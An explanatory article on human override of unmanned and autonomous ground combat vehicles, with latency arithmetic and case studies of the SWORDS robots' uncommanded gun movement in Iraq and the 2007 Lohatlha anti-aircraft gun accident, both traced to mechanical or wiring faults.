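# Autonomous tanks and unmanned ground combat vehicles: human override and the problem of uncorrected mistakes

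## How a combat vehicle runs without a crew, and how a person can stop it

An unmanned ground vehicle, or UGV, is a land vehicle that travels with no person on board. A remote operator may steer it, or onboard software may choose its path and speed. Armies use UGVs to carry supplies, clear mines, bring back the wounded and inspect suspected bombs. Some also carry weapons, from a single machine gun up to the cannon and missiles of the Uran-9, which Russia tested in Syria. People often call the armed ones robot tanks, though most are far smaller than a tank. Removing the crew protects soldiers, but it also means no one is on board to brake or stop firing when something goes wrong. Someone at a distance therefore needs an override, meaning any way to prevent, change or stop what the vehicle is doing or about to do.

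In the 1930s the Soviet Union put radio receivers into light tanks and sent these "teletanks" ahead of a crewed control tank, whose operator steered them from 500 to 1,500 metres behind. A teletank carried a machine gun or a flamethrower and could respond to between sixteen and twenty-four radio commands, sent on two frequencies to guard against jamming. If the enemy seized one, the control tank's crew had orders to destroy it with their main gun, a crude form of override. Germany's Goliath, in service from 1942, was a tracked vehicle 1.5 metres long carrying at least 60 kg of explosive. A soldier steered it with a joystick through a 650-metre cable and set off the charge through the same cable. German factories built 7,564 Goliaths, but most failed to reach their targets, and on the Normandy beaches artillery cut the cables and stranded many of them. The British Army's Wheelbarrow, a remote-controlled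 bomb-disposal robot from 1972, was more successful. The army lost more than 400 Wheelbarrows on operations, and each loss may have spared a soldier.

### The parts

*Cross-layer latency analysis for 5G NR in V2X communications*, a paper on mobile networks for connected vehicles, divides any remotely operated system into a robot with sensors and motors, a communications link, and a control station. These parts are easier to see in a civilian research car than in most military vehicles, whose makers publish little. For *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) converted a Kia Soul electric car at the University of Luxembourg. The car has drive-by-wire, so electrical signals can work the steering, brake and accelerator. A camera with a 170-degree view films the road, and a satellite and motion sensor locates the car to within centimetres. An onboard computer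 runs the driving software, and an ordinary 5G phone provides the communications link.

The control station at the other end has a 49-inch curved screen, a racing-game steering wheel, pedals and a seat that tilts with the car's movements. When the operator turns the wheel, the station sends the new position over the network as a short message. The component on the car that handles these messages runs a hundred times a second and passes the command to the steering motor. The car sends back video at 30 frames a second, along with its speed and steering angle.

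A military UGV has the same basic parts on a tougher chassis, often with tracks, and uses a military radio, a cable or a satellite connection instead of the phone. An armed one also has a weapon mount, a motorised cradle that swings and tilts the gun, usually with its own camera and an electrical trigger. The control station can be a portable box or a seat in another armoured vehicle. The US Army planned to use the second arrangement for its Robotic Combat Vehicle, a scout and escort for crewed vehicles. Operators were to ride in the crewed vehicles alongside, and the Army hoped that better navigation software might eventually let one operator control several robots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2024). IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* reports that a cheaper programme, with a cap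 of $650,000 per vehicle, has since replaced it.

The Kia's control electronics let a person in the driver's seat take over in an emergency. A UGV can't have this safety feature because no one is aboard, so every override has to come over the link or already be on the vehicle when it sets off.

### Who drives, and who decides to fire

The word "autonomous" can describe how a vehicle drives or how it uses its weapon, and a vehicle can be autonomous in one way without the other. In autonomous driving, software on the vehicle chooses the path and speed. A robot could find its own way through a forest while carrying a gun that only a distant soldier can aim and fire. A soldier could also steer a vehicle with a joystick while software on board picked out targets and shot at them. Although it could not drive itself, this second vehicle would be an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that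 can select and attack targets without further action by a person once someone has activated it.

The simplest way to drive a vehicle with no crew aboard is by remote control. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays (2022)* describes the usual form, in which the operator watches video from the vehicle and steers, brakes and accelerates as if at a driving simulator. The operator must pay attention the whole time because the vehicle has no other driver.

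An operator has less to do when supervising a vehicle. *End-to-End Teleoperated Driving Video Transmission Under 6G with AI and Blockchain* (Benito Frontelo, Pérez and colleagues, 2026) describes a passenger shuttle in a Spanish and Portuguese trial that drove itself while a remote driver watched. When an obstacle blocked the road, a request for control blinked on the driver's display. The driver steered round the obstacle and handed control back, and the shuttle resumed its route. The team ran more than twenty such sessions, some half an hour long.

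At higher levels of autonomy, the person sets terms in advance and then mostly reads reports. *Meaningful Human Command (2026)* illustrates this with an imagined mission in which a UGV carries an unconscious soldier away from a battle. Its sensors detect more dust from the trail than the plan assumed, which could give away the vehicle's position, so the software slows it down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time, which is within the limit the commander delegated. Nobody has to approve the change, and the commander gets a short message saying that the vehicle is slowing down and why. The scenario shows how this division of labour is supposed to work, but it is not evidence that a real vehicle can judge dust and danger this well. At full driving autonomy, nobody needs to monitor the vehicle.

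Weapons have their own scale of autonomy, and discussions of it mostly use two phrases. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target, and "on the loop" if the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can step in. A fully autonomous weapon operates with no person choosing the target or standing by to intervene. The official US categories are roughly similar.

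A weapon's place on the scale depends partly on orders. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort, which puts a human in the loop. If only standing orders and a software setting keep the person there, changing them can remove the person from the loop without visibly changing the drone.

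A person who is in the loop when a weapon gets its target may also have no control afterwards. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a flying munition that dives onto its target, had a human pilot for most of the flight. The pilot gave up control for the final dive, so although a person had picked the target, nobody could call off the attack in the last seconds. The guidance system could keep steering toward the target even after the link had failed.

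### The kinds of override

Overrides differ in when they act, and in whether they still work once the link has gone.

- Approval means that the machine may not fire until a person says yes. If the operator looks away or the radio fails, the gun stays silent.
- A veto is the opposite default: the machine will fire unless a person says no in time. Here a distracted operator or a dead radio means that the shot goes ahead.
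- A stop command tells a machine that is already moving or shooting to cease. A remote driver can also take over the steering, which is the better choice where halting would leave the vehicle on a railway line or in view of the enemy.
- A firing interlock is a device or software condition that keeps a weapon from firing until someone has completed separate steps, such as arming the gun with one switch and pulling the trigger with another.
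- A physical limit is a piece of hardware that makes certain movements impossible, for example a metal stop that keeps a gun from swinging round towards its own side. It works even when the software is wrong, though it cannot protect a friendly soldier who walks into the permitted arc.
- Limits set before the mission confine the machine to an area, a top speed, a period of time or a class of targets. The delegated margin on journey time in the casualty mission is one of these.
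- Lost-link behaviour is whatever the makers programmed the vehicle to do when the connection fails: stop, turn back, or carry on.

Approval, veto and the stop command all need a working link. If the link drops, a vehicle that needs approval to fire cannot fire, but one that fires unless a person vetoes it still can. This is a strong reason for anyone who expects jamming to prefer approval, although an approval rule also lets the enemy stop the gun from firing by jamming the link. The interlock, the physical limit and the mission limits are on the vehicle from the start, so they work without a link, and lost-link behaviour takes effect when the link drops.

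Benito Frontelo and colleagues' shuttle stops automatically if it receives no command for more than 300 milliseconds. At 20 km/h, it would travel about 1.7 metres in that time, before the brakes came on. Standing still is a reasonable safe state (the condition a machine falls back to after a fault) for a shuttle on a public road. But a combat vehicle that stops in the open may be an easy target, and it is not fully in a safe state if its gun is still live.

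Designers have had lists of what can go wrong for years. Slides in the archive of the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, list loss of control over the vehicle or its weapons, loss of communications, inadvertent firing, mistaken targets and an enemy who jams the machine or takes control of it. Program managers also have the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021). No single override covers all the hazards on the slides. An interlock guards against inadvertent firing, but it doesn't prevent fire at a mistaken target once the operator has completed all the steps. A rule requiring approval may catch that mistake, but it doesn't help if an electrical fault fires the gun.

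### How long an override takes

Suppose that someone steps in front of a moving UGV and the operator wants to stop it. The camera has to capture the event and the picture has to reach the screen. The operator has to notice it and react. The command then has to travel back and work the brakes. Throughout all this the vehicle keeps rolling at full speed, and only then does it begin to slow:

distance = speed × (video delay + reaction time + command delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

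If a vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with a video delay of 0.25 s, a reaction time of 1.5 s and a command delay of 0.25 s, it covers 10 × 2 = 20 metres before braking starts. If the brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second, it travels another 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5 metres, for a total stopping distance of 32.5 metres.

The half-second of machine delay is close to what engineers have measured. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with motion sensors on the steering wheels at both ends of a remote-driving system and a light detector on the operator's screen. Over a commercial 5G network, the picture took a median of 190 milliseconds to arrive, and the car's steering wheel began to move 311 milliseconds after the operator's did. The median total was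 498 milliseconds, against 516 on the older 4G network. The test covered only steering on a stationary car, so the delay for brakes on a moving vehicle could well differ.

Most of the half-second delay came from the camera and the steering mechanism, which the team estimated took about 120 and 270 milliseconds respectively. A better camera and a quicker steering motor would therefore have shortened the delay considerably. The network added only about 10 milliseconds to the command and 15 to the picture, so a faster radio would have helped this car very little.

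Military links can be slower than a city phone network. In the 2022 paper on predicted trajectories, the video delay on a long-distance radio link in an industrial district ranged from 0.18 to 0.55 s, depending on interference and terrain. A delay of 0.55 s would increase the distance in the worked example to 35.5 metres. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) cites delays on US Army test beds that commonly ran from 0.2 s to more than 1 s. The delay can also differ by direction. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), a command took about 0.1 s to reach a one-tenth-scale vehicle over a real wireless network, while the return trip took 0.3 s.

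The person's reaction time is longer than either delay, and it depends heavily on what the person expects. A driver who knows a signal is coming can get a foot to the brake in about 0.7 s, but 1.5 s is typical when an object suddenly enters the road. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection*, a study of driver-assistance cameras, gives 1.25 to 1.5 s as the ordinary average and notes that road designers assume 2.5 s to be safe. These figures all come from drivers in their own cars. An operator who is supervising several vehicles and looking at the wrong one could take much longer.

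| Change to the worked example | Before the brakes bite | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 12.5 m | 32.5 m |
| Video and command delay total 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 25 m | 12.5 m | 37.5 m |
| Operator expects the hazard and reacts in 0.7 s | 12 m | 12.5 m | 24.5 m |
| Operator reacts in 2.5 s | 30 m | 12.5 m | 42.5 m |
| Slippery ground halves the braking rate | 20 m | 25 m | 45 m |
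| Vehicle travels at half the speed | 10 m | 3.1 m | 13.1 m |

Slowing down helps more than any other change in the table because it shortens both parts of the distance. Testouri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. Their car's steering sometimes lagged the command by up to 0.75 s, and they judged the system safe only below 20 km/h.

Delay also makes the operator drive worse, so more overrides become necessary. Musicant and colleagues review an earlier UGV simulation by Brudnak in which a half-second delay cut driving speed by 30 per cent and increased deviation from the path by 148 per cent. A predictive display, which draws the vehicle where it probably is now instead of where the delayed image shows it, recovered most of the lost speed. It also reduced deviation by 35 per cent, but that is still about 60 per cent above the no-delay level (2.48 × 0.65 ≈ 1.61).

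Shorter delays seem to matter much less. Musicant and colleagues had 29 students drive a simulated city route with delays of 0.05 s and 0.15 s, and found no significant difference in performance or workload. Steering and braking were slightly sharper at the longer delay, and a group of 29 could easily miss a small effect. The predictive display made no difference either. Even where such a display helps, it corrects only the vehicle's own position, so a pedestrian who stepped out during the delay is still missing from the picture.

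### Why a shot is different

An operator may have time to correct a driving mistake before it causes an accident, but cannot stop a bullet once it has been fired. In the worked example, if the person in the road is 40 metres ahead, the operator stops the vehicle 7.5 metres short of them. A bullet travelling at 800 metres per second crosses 400 metres in about half a second, while the operator needs two seconds to see that the shot was wrong and get a stop command to the gun. The command can only prevent later rounds, and a machine gun that fires 600 rounds a minute will have fired twenty by then.

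For a weapon, the most important overrides are therefore those that act before the first round is fired: approval, the interlock, the physical limit and the limits set before the mission. Approval also involves a delay, because the operator approves the shot from an image that is already old, and the gun fires slightly later. In the same two seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves three metres, enough to enter the line of fire.

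An operator can veto an action only before the machine's time limit runs out. With the delays above, a two-second window leaves just enough time to react by reflex. Checking a second camera, or radioing another unit to ask whether the figures on the screen are its soldiers, takes far longer.

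## The SWORDS armed robots in Iraq, 2007: a gun mount that moved without a command

In June 2007 the US Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq. Soldiers drove, aimed and fired them entirely by remote control, and each gun had a firing interlock. No one has shown that a SWORDS fired without a command. Even so, the Army kept all three robots behind sandbags and did not buy the 80 more it had approved. Money was short, but an Army official also admitted that a gun had moved without a command.

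### A bomb-disposal robot with a machine gun

The Massachusetts company Foster-Miller developed SWORDS with Army engineers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. They put a light machine gun in a motorised mount on the Talon, a tracked robot 85 cm long that bomb-disposal teams already used in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006) gives a weight of about 200 pounds (90 kg), a top speed of 5 miles an hour and a battery life of two to four hours. The operator could control the robot from 400 to 800 metres away with a clear line of sight, or from 100 to 200 metres without one.

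The mount could turn the gun 30 degrees to either side. While the robot faced the enemy, the gun could point at the soldiers behind it only if the tracks turned the whole machine. But a turn of 30 degrees moves the point of aim by 58 metres at a range of 100 metres, which is enough to reach a friendly patrol off to one side.

The Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* reported in January 2005 that the Army would send 18 of the robots that spring. Approval took two years longer and came through an urgent materiel release, which is used when troops need equipment sooner than a normal programme could deliver it. Testers heated, chilled, shook and dropped the robots. Two robots logged 584 and 527 hours, against a requirement of 300. Radio interference and loss of video caused trouble, but Dean and Zecca report that the tests revealed no safety problem.

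The Picatinny engineers still asked for changes. They disabled firing on the move because the mount had no stabiliser. They made the operator arm the gun before firing it, and added a warning when communications were poor. They also added a kill switch that could power the robot down from beyond its normal working range.

The concern, according to a news report quoted by the blogger jjwiseman (2007), was that earlier machines sometimes spun out of control and that a weak signal could delay an order, including an order to fire, by up to eight seconds. The modified SWORDS ignored any command that did not arrive promptly.

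### Behind the sandbags

The three robots went to a brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division. *The Cylons Among Us* (2007), from the military news site StrategyPage, reports that the brigade's commander asked for twenty more, though the site is not one of the strongest sources. In *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007), an Army spokesman blamed limited funding for the delay in supplying the other 80.

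Senior Army leaders were uneasy about safety and had the SWORDS robots placed in fixed positions, according to Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice-president quoted in Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, a report for National Defense magazine. Quinn thought this defeated the purpose, asking "then why not just put it on a tripod".

In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, spoke at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh, and Popular Mechanics asked him what had become of SWORDS. Wired reprinted the magazine's account in *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008). Fahey said he understood that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move", and added that the robots had never opened fire when they shouldn't have. Popular Mechanics paraphrased this as the robot swinging round in the wrong direction and the Army quickly pulling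 it off the battlefield.

The story grew in later press reports. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that the robot had apparently tried to aim at American soldiers, and Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq* gave a similar account. Neither article offered any evidence beyond Fahey's sentence.

Fahey then told Wired that SWORDS was still deployed and that the Army would expand its use of armed robots. Foster-Miller called the story "an urban legend", but acknowledged three uncommanded movements, which Gizmodo reported in a follow-up. A loose wire caused one, a broken solder joint another and a failed motor the third. All three happened before the robot's safety certification in 2006, and Engadget reports that each led to further safety measures.

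The Army's own statement was vaguer. *Pandora's Box*, a Naval War College paper (Shay, 2010), quotes an official of the Army's robotics office who wrote that "some technical issues still remain" and that soldiers had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not used the gun in combat. Popular Mechanics went back to ask what the issues were and called them a mystery, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*.

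These accounts conflict less than the headlines did, and they agree that the robots stayed in Iraq, that the gun never fired without a command and that no one was harmed. It is unclear when and where the gun moved. Fahey gave no date or place, and may have meant one of the faults from testing. *Gun-toting robots*, a later National Defense article, supports that reading. It reports that commanders immediately ordered the robots into fixed positions, partly because of "involuntary movements". If so, at least some of the movements probably came before the deployment. But nobody has publicly matched the gun movement Fahey described to any of Foster-Miller's three faults.

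### How a firing interlock works

The Pentagon issued its first safety guide for unmanned systems, the *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), in the same month that SWORDS reached Iraq. Reviewers searched more than 115 existing policy and standards documents for each of the guide's rules and found no existing policy for twelve of them. These included rules on cutting power to weapons, preventing uncommanded fire, providing an abort function, avoiding shared faults and separating the arm and fire commands. Technical standards for fuzes and rocket motors covered some of these subjects, but the designers of SWORDS had little official guidance written for armed robots.

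Foster-Miller did not publish its circuits. In a design that follows the guide, with a small motor to pull the trigger, the sequence would run roughly like this:

1. The robot sets out with the gun's mechanical safety on and no electrical connection between the battery and the trigger motor. A soldier releases the mechanical safety by hand, as late as possible.
2. The operator turns a covered switch to arm the gun. The control unit sends an arm message that carries this robot's own identity number.
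3. The robot checks that the message comes from its authorised operator, is recent and suits its current mode. A robot in maintenance mode, for example, should refuse to arm. If the checks succeed, a relay (an electrically worked switch) connects the battery to the trigger circuit, and the operator's screen shows that the gun is armed.
4. The operator presses a separate fire control, which sends a different message. The robot checks that this message came after the arm message and that the arming has not expired. Only then does the motor pull the trigger.
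5. When the operator disarms the gun or the arming period runs out, the relay opens and the trigger circuit goes dead.

Cutting the power prevents a short circuit or software error from driving the motor. Requiring separate messages protects against a single slip of the hand or garbled signal. The Department of Defense adds that the two messages should not both originate on the vehicle, and that a robot must never treat an arm command as permission to fire. SWORDS had a version of these safeguards. The report that jjwiseman quoted describes a three-part arming process with physical and electronic safeties.

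A mechanical safety is also harder to trust on a robot. A gunner in a crewed vehicle can look at the catch, whereas a remote operator has to rely on a signal from the machine.

The stop switch needs a path that bypasses the main computer, because a button that only sends that computer another message will do nothing when it has frozen. The Pentagon's 2007 definition of an emergency stop is a circuit that overrides the controls, removes drive power and halts all moving parts without causing new hazards. A safer arrangement uses a second receiver that holds the main power relay closed only while it detects a steady signal. Pressing the button ends the signal and cuts the power, but an enemy can also stop the robot by jamming the signal. Dean and Zecca do not specify whether the SWORDS kill switch bypassed the main computer.

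Someone can also trigger a kill switch by accident. In its 2021 successor to the guide, the Department of Defense gives the example of a switch that needs two actions in a fixed order. This prevents a careless knock from shutting down the robot in the middle of a fight, but also slows an operator who needs to stop it at once.

None of these devices controls where the gun points. The aiming motors need power while the operator is still searching for a target, so the mount can swing while the trigger circuit is dead, which would fit what Fahey described. An unintended swing is much more dangerous once the operator has armed the gun and begun to fire, because the interlock is then open and the rounds go wherever the mount points. The physical limits on the mount are then the main protection for soldiers nearby. Whatever the Army's reasons for the sandbags, a robot that could not turn on its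 tracks could aim only within a 60-degree arc.

### When one fault defeats two safeguards

The Department of Defense asks for at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent firing by itself. The features are hard to make independent when both rely on the same computer, radio or battery. Engineers call a single event that defeats several safeguards a common cause.

The guide describes a real case in which a research aircraft's flight-control computer crashed on the ground the day before a flight. Ordinary code had overwritten safety-critical data in shared memory. On an armed robot, a similar error could change both the record of whether the gun is armed and the record of whether the operator has pressed the trigger, so the two checks would fail together.

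A shared communications system can cause the same trouble even when nothing is broken. In a test with two ground vehicles, the operator of one logged in to the other and controlled it, although its own operator had not handed it over. If the vehicles had carried guns, the first operator could have sent proper arm and fire commands, in the right order, to the wrong robot. Each message should therefore carry the robot's identity number.

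A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails on one mission in 1,000, in a way that would let a false firing signal through. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same mission is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that both safeguards run on one computer, and that on one mission in 10,000 a fault in the computer defeats them together. The chance of losing both becomes:

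1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/9,900

Sharing a computer makes it about a hundred times more likely that both safeguards fail together, even though the shared fault is ten times rarer than a failure of either safeguard. If the Army had bought its 80 robots and sent each on one mission a day, they would have completed 29,200 missions a year. Both safeguards would then fail together about once in 34 years if they were independent, but about three times a year if they shared the computer. A third safeguard on the same computer would hardly help, since the same fault would disable it too.

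Moving one safeguard to separate hardware with its own power supply does help. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle that runs its stability checks on a different processor from its navigation software. It also recommends keeping safety data in two areas of memory and comparing the copies before use. That would catch an overwritten value, but not a power surge that damages the whole computer.

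The operator can also be a common cause, since one mistake about a target leads to both the arm command and the fire command. A second person who has to agree is a more independent check, provided they have other information.

The 2021 guide keeps the rule about two messages but moves it from the headline precepts to the detailed recommendations. It adds that AI functions must not be able to subvert the arming safeguards, and it leaves policy on autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

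### Why an unexplained movement cost so much trust

Fahey told the Pittsburgh conference that after the turret moved, "everybody lost confidence in it". The gun had not fired, but an unexplained fault is much harder to accept than one with a known cause. Once engineers have found a loose wire, they can fix it, look for the same weakness elsewhere and work out what else the wire could have affected. If nobody knows why the gun moved, nobody can rule out that the same fault might affect the trigger or occur while the gun is armed.

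The test hours could not settle the matter either. Even if the two robots had run their combined 1,111 hours without an uncommanded movement, the true rate could still plausibly have been as high as one every 370 hours. This follows from a statistician's rule of thumb that after *n* hours without an event, the rate could be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. Three robots on guard for eight hours a day would reach 370 hours in just over a fortnight, and a soldier who has to work in front of the gun would want a much lower rate.

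Fahey blamed haste, telling the conference that SWORDS had been developed without thorough engineering because it answered an urgent request. The Department of Defense had made the same complaint in 2007 about prototypes that reached the troops without an effective safety programme. Quinn thought the obstacle was that the Army had not worked out how to use armed robots, and could not until it had enough of them to train with. Both were probably right, and the two problems made each other worse, since having few robots left few hours in which to find faults or build confidence.

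### Armed American ground robots since SWORDS

Fahey also warned that a serious accident could keep armed robots out of the Army for 10 to 20 years. A computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun had killed nine soldiers in South Africa six months earlier. SWORDS caused no such accident, but armed robots were still delayed.

QinetiQ, which had bought Foster-Miller, built a successor called MAARS with a heavier machine gun and four grenade launchers. Shay describes it as safer and easier to control, but it did not become standard equipment, partly because the Pentagon had not formally asked for such a machine. *Realizing an Armed Unmanned Ground System DoD Capability*, a set of conference slides from 2008, found no recognised requirement outside Future Combat Systems, a huge modernisation programme that the Pentagon cancelled the following year. Communications of the ACM reported that in October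 2013 four companies showed robots that could hit pop-up targets at 150 metres with machine guns. The Army was then still trying to find out whether armed robots could support soldiers on foot.

The Robotic Combat Vehicle was the Army's most serious attempt to find a place for armed robots. In 2023 the Army hired four companies to build prototypes of a light version, but it cancelled the programme in 2025, before any vehicles entered regular service. The $650,000 price cap on the replacement suggests that by then cost was a bigger worry than the risk of a gun moving without a command.

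## The Lohatlha gun accident, 2007: a fault too fast for anyone to stop

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun on a training range at Lohatlha, in South Africa's Northern Cape, swung round and fired along a row of other guns, killing nine soldiers. It was a towed 35 mm gun with a crew of four and a computer to help them aim, not a robot vehicle. The accident is still relevant here because it was probably too quick for anyone to stop by hand, and because an official inquiry worked out which part had failed. Nobody did that publicly for the gun movement that Fahey described on SWORDS.

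### The morning of the accident

The gun was an Oerlikon Mark V, a Swiss design with two barrels that can each fire 550 explosive shells a minute. Eight of these guns stood in a row facing north, 20 metres apart, with ground targets 1.5 to 2 km in front of them. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to Parliament in a statement published as *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007).

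The gun has two modes. In electric mode, the barrels move freely within safety boundaries stored in the computer. In manual mode, the crew points the gun at the target and clamps the barrels in place. All eight crews were using manual mode that morning, and it was their first exercise with live ammunition.

Soon after firing began, the gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage. Technicians repaired it while the other seven kept firing, which Lekota called a normal drill. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired a burst down the row. The shells struck the next gun and killed or injured soldiers at the guns beyond it. Nine people died and 15 were injured. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), some survivors lost right hands or right legs because all the fire came from their right.

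On this account the crew meant to fire, and only the gun's swing was unintended. A firing interlock like the one on SWORDS would have made no difference, because the soldiers had already completed every step needed to shoot.

### How long the burst lasted

Newspapers first described a much longer incident. In *9 killed in army horror* (2007), published the day after the accident, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis wrote that the gun turned through 360 degrees, sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied two 250-round magazines. They wrote that an officer tried to shut it down but could not because "the computer gremlin had taken over". Democracy Now!'s *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007) called the weapon a robotic cannon.

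Lekota gave a figure of 15 to 20 shots from one barrel. The published text of the statement has them fired "in under a second", while the Mail & Guardian's report of the speech has one-eighth of a second. At 550 rounds a minute, the number of shells from one barrel in that time is:

550 ÷ 60 × 1/8 ≈ 1.1

The interval between shells is about 0.11 seconds, so one barrel could fire at most two shells in an eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives a third version, in which the gun fired eight shells in two seconds.

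| Account | Shells | Time given | Time needed at 550 a minute per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosken and colleagues | 500, from two barrels | None | 27 s |
| Lekota, published text | 15 to 20, from one barrel | Under 1 s | 1.5 to 2.1 s |
| Lekota, as the Mail & Guardian reported the speech | 15 to 20, from one barrel | 0.125 s | 1.5 to 2.1 s |
| Engelbrecht | 8 | 2 s | 0.8 s from one barrel |

Lekota's count fits "under a second" if both barrels fired, or Engelbrecht's two seconds if only one did. The figure of an eighth of a second can't be right unless the count is badly wrong. A burst of one or two seconds seems most likely, but the findings Lekota later announced did not settle how long it lasted.

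Some reports mixed conflicting versions of the accident. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) describes the officer trying and failing to stop a burst that lasted an eighth of a second and ended only when the gun ran out of ammunition. An eighth of a second is too short for anyone to begin to intervene or for the gun to empty its magazines.

The length of the runaway determines whether a better stop button would have saved anyone. If it lasted 27 seconds, the button probably would have. But one barrel fires 14 shells in the 1.5 seconds a surprised person takes to react, and seven in the 0.7 seconds someone expecting trouble takes. A shell leaves the barrel at 1,175 metres per second and reaches a gun 20 metres away in less than a fiftieth of a second.

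### What broke

One early theory was that software was at fault. Richard Young, who ran a defence electronics company, told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. Young had worked on upgrades to the army's air-defence guns in the mid-1990s and said he had seen one go out of control several times during firing trials. The testers had put a steel pole on each side of the gun with a rope between them, and the gun eventually knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon warned against making this model fully automatic.

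Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at Jane's, thought a jammed shell had probably set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quotes him as saying it was "not a robot gone out of control".

O'Halloran was right that the cause was mechanical, though the board of inquiry found a different fault. Lekota announced the board's findings on 25 January 2008 (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). On gun 124, the connection had broken between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. According to Engelbrecht, the army and the police both ruled out software and human negligence.

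If the lever switches the gun between hand and motor drive, as its name suggests, a break there could leave the lever at "hand" while the motor was still driving the gears. That would explain how a gun in manual mode could swing so fast. This is an inference, and the published findings do not explain why the clamp failed to hold the gun.

Inspectors then checked the army's other guns of this type and found sheared pins in ten out of 48. A random selection of eight of the 48 for an exercise would have had an 87 per cent chance of including at least one with a sheared pin. Yet there is no public record of the other guns with sheared pins going out of control, so a sheared pin was probably not enough to cause the accident without another failure, perhaps with the clamp or during the repair.

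### Who knew, and who checked

The board's technical committee found that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country. Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure, how to correct the fault, or what maintenance was required. He did not name the company or the country, and did not know whether anyone had died in the earlier case.

The manufacturer's side is missing. Oerlikon's local agent, Intertechnic, did not answer ITWeb's questions in October, and in January Lekota did not know whether the manufacturer accepted responsibility. The accusation therefore depends on the claims of a ministry that had reasons to blame a supplier. The ten broken pins support part of the accusation, since they suggest that the army's routine maintenance did not include a check for this fault.

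The soldiers' union, Sandu, blamed the age and maintenance of the guns. In Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007), it called on the army to withdraw all such weapons until independent experts had checked them. The board recommended that the army inspect and repair every gun, train without live ammunition in the meantime, have the weapon redesigned and repeat its acceptance tests.

Young was sure there had been negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a chosen arc, had apparently not been in place. They would have halted the swing, he said, and cut off the mount's electrical and hydraulic power. Young had been wrong about the software and did not say where his information came from. But Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, asked about the same safeguard, pointing out that the gun also had fixed pins to limit the area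 it could fire into. The findings that Lekota announced did not include an answer to his question.

The government did not release the full report, although Lekota had promised a transparent investigation. By January 2008 the minister's spokesman was saying that the whole report was unlikely to be published, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, Groenewald was still asking for it under a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu. Sisulu told Parliament that because the matter was sensitive, the chief of the defence force would brief her on the findings in person if she asked.

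### Limits that work without a person

A metal end-stop on the mount is the strongest protection against a fault this fast, and it would hardly have restricted the crews' firing at Lohatlha. With stops 10 degrees to either side, each gun could still have covered a strip about 530 metres wide at a range of 1,500 metres. The neighbouring guns, 90 degrees away, would have been well outside that arc.

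A stop has to be strong, as Young's poles showed. The energy it must absorb rises with the square of the gun's turning speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. Someone can also forget to fit the stop. A related weakness led to the deaths of two British soldiers at Castlemartin in Wales in 2017, when a tank gun exploded. SHP's *Castlemartin soldier deaths* reports that the coroner found the main cause was that the gun could fire without a key sealing part. A designer can guard against a missing stop by running the trigger circuit through a contact in it, so that the gun won't fire unless the stop is fitted.

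A no-fire sector lets the gun turn in any direction but disconnects the trigger while the barrel points somewhere forbidden. This suits a weapon that may need to turn full circle, such as one on a vehicle. Either a switch pressed by the turning mount or a software rule can disconnect the trigger. The computerised boundaries on the Lohatlha guns did a similar job, but according to Lekota they applied only in electric mode. A limit is a poor safeguard if it stops applying when the crew changes mode, particularly if the mode selector is the part that breaks.

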